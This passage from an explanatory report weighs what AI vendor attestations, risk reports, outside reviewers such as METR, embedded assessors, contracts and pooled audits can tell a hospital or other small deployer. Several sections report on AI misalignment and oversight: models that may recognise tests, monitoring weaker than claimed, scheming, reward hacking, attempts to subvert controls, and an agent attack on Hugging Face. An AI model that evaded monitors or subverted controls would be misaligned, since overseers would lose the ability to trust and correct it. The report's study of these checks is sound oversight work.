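| Certificate of company process, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, named responsibilities and routines for assessing risk | A certification body that the vendor pays | A well-run company may sell a poor model |
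| Contract warranty | A promise, with a remedy if the vendor breaks it | Nobody, until there is a dispute | The customer may be unable to prove the breach |
| Technical proof | Which model or software produced an answer | The customer's own software | The right model may give a wrong answer |

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's tests and known weaknesses. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It sets no limit on error rates, so a vendor could follow it fully and still sell a service that leaves out one allergy in fifty.

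Even an honest vendor may not know how its product will perform at a particular hospital. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that deployers lack information about how developers made a system, and that developers may make inaccurate claims because they don't know enough about where it will be used. Epic, for example, could not have documented one correct alert threshold for its sepsis model, because the right threshold differed so much between hospitals.

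### When a certificate is informative

A certificate helps a buyer only if bad vendors rarely get it. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 vendors are bad, and that 855 of the 900 good ones (95%) hold some certificate. If 80 of the bad vendors are certified too, then 80 of the 935 certified vendors are bad. That is 8.6%, barely below the 10% among all vendors. If only 20 of the bad vendors are certified, the share falls to 20 of 875, or 2.3%.

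| Share of bad vendors with the certificate | Chance that a certified vendor is bad | Chance that an uncertified vendor is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

In the first row, the certificate makes a vendor slightly more suspect, because bad vendors get it more often than good ones. This could happen if good vendors can sell on their reputation while bad ones need the certificate. In the 80% row, holding the certificate means little, but lacking it triples the buyer's suspicion. A buyer can use such a certificate to draw up a shortlist, but it is less useful for choosing from that list.

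Between 86% and 95.5% of vendors hold the certificate in every row, so the buyer can't tell which row applies by counting certified vendors. Knowing how many applicants the certifier turned down, and why, would help more. A certifier that has never refused anyone is probably near the top of the table.

Several weak certificates are also worth less than they look. Suppose a vendor has a 10% chance of being bad and holds five independent certificates, each of which 80% of bad vendors and 95% of good ones get. The five together lower that chance to 4.5%. One strict certificate is stronger evidence than all five. The five are also unlikely to be independent, because a company with a good compliance department will tend to pass them all.

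The answer also depends on what counts as a bad vendor. Vendors with careless data security may rarely get a security certificate, in which case having one is good evidence of security. But there is no obvious reason why vendors whose drafts omit allergies would get one less often than others, so the certificate may be no evidence about the fault the hospital cares about most, even if the auditors did their job well.

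### What vendors publish

Two projects have counted what AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. It checked whether each company adequately disclosed 100 pieces of information, from the sources of training data to the effects of the finished model. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

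The average score was about 41 out of 100.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but has since fallen. Some of the fall is probably because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But some companies also stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing its training used in the 2024 edition, but not in the 2025 one.

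For a buyer, the most worrying result is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a model trained on the questions in a medical exam, its score on that exam partly reflects memorization. A hospital that reads "92% on medical questions" in a system card can't tell how much of that accuracy would carry over to new patients.

The index measures disclosure, not quality, so a company could score 95 by fully describing a mediocre model. The scores also partly reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better. Encouragingly for deployers, the companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers or to both. This may be because business customers ask for documents and get them, although Wan and colleagues didn't test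 that explanation.

But the hospital buys a product, and products have thinner documentation than models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It has 45 fields of information for each agent, filled in from public sources. A second person checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Eight of the fields were about safety, and across the 30 agents, 135 of these 240 safety fields were empty. Among agents for businesses, two thirds of the safety fields were empty.

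Staufer and colleagues found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the 30 agents, and no results from the company's own safety tests for 25. But they found a documented compliance standard for all but five, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, a common audit of a company's data controls. Certificates were much easier to find than test results. Some of the missing tests may have been done, since the researchers used only what companies had made public or told them by email. But a customer without special access would have found the same gap.

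HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets companies build their own agents. HubSpot lists compliance certifications and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but gives no methods or results. The product runs on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI documents at length, but that documentation doesn't establish how a model will work with HubSpot's templates and the customer's settings. The researchers point out that neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see the other's part of the system.

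The hospital's drafting service has the same structure. Its vendor might send the system card for the general model inside the product, but even if the card is accurate, the tests behind it did not include the vendor's own instructions and filters. Only four of the 30 agents in the index had their own system cards. A niche medical vendor could well disclose less than the companies behind those agents, because the index covers large or popular companies and leaves out products for a single field.

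Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but it still got worse a few months later, and customers were the first to notice. This doesn't contradict the disclosures, which covered safety rather than everyday quality, but it suggests that deployers should keep monitoring even well-documented products.

### A risk report and its reviewers

A vendor's report is worth more if someone independent has read the evidence behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports since 2025, sometimes with access to unpublished material.

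In the first report, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not quite negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's similar verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 but noted misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed.

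METR was harsher about the next report, which put the risk from AI systems automating research at "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had also withheld five passages from the public version. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise its public text, so outside review can also improve a document.

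Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The chapter bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment. According to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the overall rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It had not noticed the gap at the time, so no earlier document could have warned customers about it.

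METR reviewed the misalignment chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

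The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, without the closer access that METR later received, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

### What a customer could have concluded

A customer with only the public report could have learned the rating, whether it had risen or fallen, and a fair amount about the argument. The report lists its own weak points, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, so a careful reader could have decided that the case was uncertain. But the reader could not have worked out from the public text that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse.

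The reason for a low risk rating would matter most when the customer decided whether to upgrade. A good safeguard might still work on next year's model. But if the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the rating stops being reassuring once the vendor sells a more capable one. Two customers could both accept a "low" rating, one because of the safeguards and the other because of the limited capabilities, and only the second would know to ask about the risk again when the model changed.

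The review corrects the public report, but the customer has to take the correction on trust too. METR's agreement with the rating can be weighed in the same way as a certificate. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is really high, and that reviewers would accept a "low" rating 95% of the time when it was right and half the time when it was wrong. Their agreement then reduces the 10% to 5.5%. Nobody knows the real figures, but reviewers who doubt that a report's methods would detect a higher risk are warning readers that their chance of accepting a wrong rating may not be small. Their criticism of the monitoring is probably more informative than their agreement, because they had seen evidence for the criticism and had nothing obvious to gain by making it.

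Giving an outside assessor deeper access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge these for themselves.

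A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rating such as "low" doesn't show how near a model is to the next level.

The risk reports deal almost entirely with catastrophes, a category that does not include a wrong dose in a hospital's discharge letter. About one page of the August chapter covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models used outside Anthropic, which it rates as unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use. Reading all 186 pages would not help a hospital judge whether the model handles penicillin allergies correctly. The reports do give the hospital some evidence of how the vendor treats bad news. A company that admits to an eleven-month gap might be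 more likely to tell customers about the next fault, though it might also just be better at finding faults than a competitor that has admitted to none.

### Proofs of which model answered

Technical proofs cover much less than a risk report, but the customer can check them without trusting the vendor's description. One way to produce them is with special hardware, which Cai and colleagues noted only the provider can install. The chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and the customer's software checks the signature. The customer has to trust the manufacturer, and somebody still has to establish that the software named in the statement contains the advertised model.

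Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve. It relies on a zkSNARK, a kind of proof that is short, quick to check, and reveals nothing about the secret data involved. In outline, it works like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. It cannot later find other weights that match the same code.
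2. When the model answers a request, the provider also produces a proof that the committed weights generated that answer.
3. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, without ever seeing the weights.

This would catch a reseller that secretly passes requests to a cheaper model, a substitution that statistical tests often miss. It also removes the need for a trusted copy of the model, which no customer of a closed model has.

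The drawback is cost. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The earlier estimate put the computing for one discharge letter at 28 cents. If the price rose in proportion, a letter with a proof would cost $20 to $27, and a year of letters $78,000 to $106,000.

The hospital would need proofs for only a sample of letters. If it could pick 40 at random after they arrived and demand proofs for those, it would pay roughly $800 to $1,100 a year. A vendor that used the wrong model for a tenth of its letters would have a 98.5% chance of getting caught. This assumes that the vendor keeps the records needed to prove an old answer and that the product passes the proofs on to the hospital. FlashProve is a prototype, so for now the hospital can use this calculation only to decide what to ask for later.

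Even a perfect proof would leave most of the hospital's problem unsolved. It would show that the same model wrote the letter, but that model could still omit the same allergy every week. The proof might also miss changes elsewhere in the product, like the ones that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. Its main value to a deployer would be to show that the model the hospital tested is still the one running, which would keep old test results valid.

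### What a small customer can get into a contract

A warranty differs from the other attestations because the vendor may have to pay if it is false. How much this protects the customer depends mostly on the contract's cap on the vendor's liability. If the hospital pays $40,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most 4% of a $1 million claim over a wrong dose, and only after proving that the vendor was at fault.

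Like a strict certificate, a warranty can still carry information because a bad vendor can't afford it. Suppose the vendor agrees to pay $500 for each seriously wrong letter beyond 20 a year. A service that gets one letter in 400 wrong would produce ten and owe nothing. One that gets one in 20 wrong would produce 200, and if the hospital found them all, the vendor would owe $90,000, more than twice its fee. If the hospital found only half, the vendor would owe $40,000. A vendor that knows its error rate is high should refuse this clause, so a refusal would be evidence about the error rate that the hospital couldn't get from a brochure. But if the clause capped payments at one year's fees, a bad vendor could sign and lose no more than a year's revenue from one small customer.

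A vendor may also refuse for innocent reasons. It doesn't know the hospital's patients, as NTIA's point about missing information implies, and it can't control what doctors type into the record. It may depend on a model supplier that gives it no warranty to pass on.

A small hospital also has little bargaining power, since the vendor has little reason to pay a lawyer to rewrite its standard terms for one small customer. Even well-known researchers have trouble getting answers from AI companies. When Staufer and colleagues asked companies to correct their entries in an index of 30 AI agents, 23% replied in some form, and only four of the agents received substantive comments. Unlike the researchers, the hospital would be a paying customer, but it probably can't embarrass a company in public as they could. Standard practice also tends to leave work to the buyer. The index found that business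 platforms generally rely on the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and that platforms for building agents often make safeguards optional.

The hospital should therefore ask for terms that require almost nothing from the vendor. One is notice before the underlying model changes, since the vendor can send the same message to every customer. The hospital should also ask for the name of that model, which it needs to choose a checker that doesn't share the model's errors, and a fixed price for test drafts.

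The most valuable contract term would let the hospital cancel without penalty if its weekly rerun of test records sets off an alarm and a repeat on the same day does too. Two false alarms in a row are so rare that an honest vendor would risk very little by agreeing. The term would also avoid any argument about who was to blame for a particular letter. Negotiating terms like this works best before the hospital signs, when it can still compare vendors by the terms they accept.

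### What EU law makes model providers hand over

In the EU, the law requires vendors to provide some of this information, regardless of the customer's bargaining power. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has obliged providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build AI systems on them. The documentation must let those companies understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties. An annex sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and versions, architecture, number of parameters, and information about its training data.

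Providers may still protect trade secrets. The duty doesn't cover models under a free and open-source licence whose weights and other details are public, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

The right to the model developer's documentation belongs to the company that builds the system. If the hospital buys a finished drafting service, the vendor can demand the documentation from the developer, but the hospital can only ask the vendor to share it, and the vendor may decline. A deployer that doesn't build the system can directly read a public summary of the model's training content, which Article 53 also requires, even from open-source developers. From that summary, the hospital might learn whether the model was trained on medical text, but not how well it reads a medication chart.

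Article 13 requires the provider of the finished system to give deployers instructions and accuracy figures. However, this duty is one of the postponed high-risk rules, which may never cover the drafting service.

If a hospital's own staff build a drafting tool on a general model and put it into use under the hospital's name, the hospital becomes the provider of that system and can claim the model's documentation itself. It also takes on the Act's duties for providers, which for a high-risk system are much heavier than a deployer's. A small hospital would be unwise to build a tool just to get the documentation, but one that has already done so should ask the model's developer for it.

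## Audits that many deployers share

Suppose a thorough outside audit of the drafting service costs 500,000 euros. A hospital that pays 40,000 euros a year for the service could not justify that expense alone. If 200 hospitals that use the service split the bill, each pays 2,500 euros, or about 6% of its annual fee.

The pool can also hire specialists that no small hospital employs. If a specialist charges 1,000 euros a day, one hospital's 2,500 euros buys two and a half days, barely enough to read the vendor's documents, while the pool can pay for 500 days. For comparison, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. That is roughly 140 working days.

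Pooling also gives deployers more bargaining power. The vendor can afford to lose one hospital's 40,000 euros a year, but 200 hospitals together pay it 8 million. It would also rather answer one auditor's questions than 200 questionnaires. The pool might therefore get information that no single member could, such as test results for each type of patient, the instructions and filters the vendor has added to the model, and a log of every change in the past year.

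It would probably not get access to the model's internals. The drafting vendor does not have the weights, and 8 million euros spent with a drafting vendor means very little to a leading AI developer.

### Free-riding and scope

Suppose the audit is worth 4,000 euros to each hospital, because it will prevent some errors and save some staff time. Together the hospitals would gain 800,000 euros from an audit that costs 500,000, so it is worth doing. But each hospital would do better if it kept its 2,500 euros and let the other 199 pay. If the auditor finds that the service drops allergies from long records, the vendor will fix the product for every customer, including those that paid nothing.

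If 76 hospitals reason this way, the remaining 124 have to pay 4,032 euros each. That is more than the audit is worth to them, so the plan fails. Keeping the report secret from non-members would help only a little, because they would still get the repaired product.

The hospitals could agree that nobody pays unless all 200 sign. Then no hospital can get the audit for free, but a single hospital can stop it by refusing. A more practical solution is for the vendor to add 2,500 euros to every customer's contract and pass the money to a fund that the hospitals control. No customer can opt out, and the vendor loses nothing if customers accept the higher price. The hospitals would have to make sure that the vendor only collects the money and has no say in who gets it.

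Members also have to agree on what the auditor should examine. A large hospital with its own lawyers may care most about where patient data goes. The 60-bed hospital wants to know how often the doses are wrong, especially for the tenth of its patients who are on dialysis. If only 15 of the 200 members treat many dialysis patients, they will be outvoted, and if votes are weighted by contribution, the smallest members will be outvoted on most questions. One compromise is to spend 400,000 euros on a common list and let each member direct the last 500 euros of its share. The 15 dialysis hospitals could then pool their money to buy seven and a half days of the auditor's time.

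Members may also disagree about how clearly the auditor should write. A hospital that has read about a fault and keeps using the service could be in a worse legal position than one that never knew. Some members may therefore prefer to pay 2,500 euros each for a report with a reassuring summary and few specifics, which would help protect them from blame.

### What a pool cannot test for its members

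Suppose each of the 200 hospitals contributes 150 random letters to the audit, and its own doctors compare them with the patients' records. At five minutes a letter, this takes 12.5 hours per hospital. If all 30,000 pooled letters were clean, the 3/m rule would put the overall failure rate below 0.01%, a far lower bound than any single hospital could establish.

Now suppose the service works perfectly at 199 hospitals but gets 10% of letters wrong at the last one, where doctors use their own abbreviations for kidney doses. The auditor would expect to find 15 bad letters in 30,000, a failure rate of 0.05%. Most buyers would be very pleased with that figure, but it would not show that the last hospital, which sends 4,000 letters a year, sends 400 bad ones.

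The auditor can avoid this by reporting each hospital's results separately, but each result then depends on only 150 letters, and finding no errors in them shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. The sepsis model had the same problem on a smaller scale, because its accuracy varied within a single hospital network.

A pool should therefore spend its money on what is the same for every member, such as the model, the vendor's filters and how the vendor handles updates. Members still have to test on their own patients, though the pool can make that cheaper by writing the checklist and database queries once for all of them. The audit also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model, so each member needs something like the weekly rerun to notice the change.

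### Changing who pays the auditor

Without a pool, the vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effects of changing that arrangement.

From 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit. Certified private firms visited each factory three times a year, measured pollutants in its water and air, and sent the results to the state regulator. The factories hired and paid these firms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently never took the measurements.

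The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 factories that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
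4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings in audit reports falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look believable. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

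Duflo and colleagues report that old-style audits found 7% of factories over the limit for particulate matter, when 59% were. If every factory the auditors reported was in fact over the limit, then so were 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a factory was breaking the rule only from 59% to 56%, which made it almost worthless to the regulator as a certificate.

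Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

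Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues argue that this is because honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

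### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI vendor picks and pays the firm that certifies it. In any industry, an auditor who depends on the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The experiment is unusually good evidence that this matters, because the researchers knew the true readings.

The remedy would be harder to copy in AI. A second team can put an instrument in the same pipe ten days later and get a comparable number. Rechecking also works for an AI audit that counts errors in letters. A second firm could reread a random fifth of the letters, and if the auditor had invented ten results, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of them was rechecked. Rechecking works much less well for a judgement such as "the risk is low", because there is no measurement to repeat.

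Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms taking part in the first year. Assigning auditors at random is pointless if only a handful of organisations can do the work, which is probably the case for examining a leading model's training. More firms should be able to audit a drafting service, because that work is mostly comparing letters with records.

The biggest difference is that the factories had a regulator. A factory that refused an audit risked closure, and even so about 30% of the factories submitted no report in a given year. A software vendor can refuse an audit without that risk. To have anything like the regulator's power, the hospitals would need contracts that let them all leave without penalty if the pool's auditor finds more than an agreed number of errors.

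The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The second-year bonus seems to have had its own effect, since auditors' reported readings jumped when it began. But the researchers argue that the other parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. The researchers also warn that results could weaken over a longer period if auditors and recheckers began to collude.

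The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost a total of about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300.

### Banks that audit suppliers together

European banks already pool audits of their technology suppliers. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allow a bank to audit a supplier jointly with the supplier's other customers, or to use certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides. For critical functions, a bank should not rely on those certificates and reports alone over time. It should check that they cover the systems it uses, and keep the right to ask for a wider scope and to carry out its own audit. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of banks and insurers, has examined large cloud companies for its members.

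The pool works partly because each member already has a right to inspect. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm's contract for a critical technology service must include rights of access, inspection and audit. The banks only have to agree to use their rights together. The AI Act gives no equivalent right to hospitals that buy a drafting service, so their pool would first have to negotiate for one.

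The finance rules define technology services broadly enough that an AI model that a bank uses over the internet should usually count. A bank could therefore extend a joint cloud audit to its AI supplier without waiting for a new law. But cloud audits mostly cover security and whether the service will stay up. An auditor who is good at checking those may not know how to test whether a model's answers about mortgages are right.

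### Assessors inside AI companies

The closest thing to a deep shared audit of an AI developer began in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR for this. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and its funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies.

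Anthropic gave up the right to block publication, but it can still require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

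OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside groups, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ from group to group:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says they will look for attempts by models to subvert controls, in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use.
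- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, as OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes clear. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

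OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks assessors find out what they have missed by talking to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

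Set beside Gujarat, the AI arrangements solve one part of the problem and leave others alone.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who decides what the auditor sees | What the audited party can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Audit regulations | Nothing officially, but it can shop for a lenient auditor |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | Audit regulations | Nothing |
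| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Information in agreed categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce, except for computing and equipment | OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models it hasn't released |

METR and Transluce don't depend on fees from the companies they assess, which removes the worst incentive of Gujarat's old system. But each company chose its assessor and can choose another next year. That could still make an assessor cautious, because it needs access to leading models to study them.

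Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the six METR staff were announced, and argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

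METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It has said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports was far from adequate, and Gujarat's old system produced nothing like that. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR can publish criticism but can't make Anthropic act on it. Anthropic compared the arrangement to a bank examiner, but bank examiners have a regulator's backing.

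### Nobody can repeat the reading

The AI arrangements also lack the rechecks used in Gujarat. In August, METR began an assessment of Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and the company cut most of the key evidence. Anthropic has since described narrower categories of information to redact, but they include details of model design, so it is unclear whether future reports will have fewer gaps.

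A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing material. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the full report or the omitted information because it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A pool of hospitals is unlikely to be able to check evidence that was withheld from a parliamentary committee.

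OpenAI's terms raise a similar difficulty. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see them in full.

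These disclosures have some value to a reader who can't see the evidence. A customer should give a favourable conclusion less weight if Transluce reports that OpenAI turned down its three most important requests, and can give it more if the report says OpenAI approved everything and cut nothing.

Redaction can be lighter than this. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. One assessor who asks several vendors the same questions is also more useful to a buyer than four assessors with different assignments, because the buyer can compare the answers.

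### What deployers can do with the findings

Apollo Research argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because these problems arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.

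That is a good argument for anyone worried about what happens inside an AI company, but following it takes the assessors further from what most deployers need to know. The hospital uses a finished model inside somebody else's product, and none of these assessments covers the product.

They would change almost no decision at the 60-bed hospital. METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, is of great public importance but gives the hospital no information about penicillin. At most, the hospital might conclude that the model behind its drafting service will change more often and decide to keep up the weekly rerun.

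A bank that lets an AI agent act on its accounts has more to gain. One of Apollo's questions is whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to get around its controls. If the answer were no, the bank could immediately take away the agent's permission to move money and let it only prepare payments for a person to approve. The bank could take that precaution without seeing the evidence, and it would lose little if the finding were wrong.

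Transluce's review could help any buyer who relies on OpenAI's published safety results, because it assesses how well the tests behind those results capture bad behaviour. The ban on publishing results about unreleased models seriously limits what the public can learn, but it matters less to customers, who can't buy those models. The ban would still hurt customers if Transluce found a fault in an internal model that OpenAI later sold.

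An assessor with this kind of access could quickly answer some questions that matter to every deployer: how much warning product vendors get before a model changes, what share of requests the last fault affected and for how long, and how much the training data overlapped with the published tests. The assessor would need documents and interviews but wouldn't have to publish anything about a model's design. Deployers currently have no say in assessors' assignments. If the developer agreed, a pool of deployers could fund a few weeks of an assessor's time on condition that the answers be public, and might get more for its money than by trying to examine a leading model itself.

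### Sharing the questions

Small public bodies have started by sharing standard documents, which is cheaper than an audit. The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly American public agencies that the city of San José launched in 2023, shares model policies and contract terms. It also has a standard fact sheet on which vendors describe their AI systems, including how they were trained and tested and where they perform badly.

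A shared form gives a town with one IT manager a decent list of questions for free, and the vendor can fill it in once and send it to everybody. Free-riding does no harm here, since one town's use of the form doesn't make it less useful to another. A shared form also makes a refusal easier to interpret, because even a buyer with no technical staff can see when a vendor has left the box for error rates empty and its competitors have filled it in.

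The answers are still the vendor's own statements, so they have the weaknesses of any attestation. Counting the agencies that use the form would not prove that it works. Better evidence would be a vendor losing a contract because of its answers, or fixing its product before filling in the form.

Agencies could do more by pooling money to check a few answers. If 50 towns each paid 200 euros, the 10,000 euros would buy ten days of a specialist's time at the earlier rate. The specialist could pick one claim at random from each of ten vendors' forms and spend a day testing each claim. As in Gujarat, vendors would know that someone might check one of their answers, but not which one.

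## Cases in which oversight existed on paper

A town can send every bidder the standard fact sheet, file the answers and buy the product it had already chosen. It would then have a record of oversight that didn't affect its decision. Some scholars argue that rules requiring oversight often work out this way and do harm. They say that the overseers can't do the task, that the record makes flawed systems look safe and therefore acceptable, and that blame moves from the people who made or chose the system to the people who use it.

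### Overseers who can't do the task

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can overrule the algorithm, understands it and also weighs other information.

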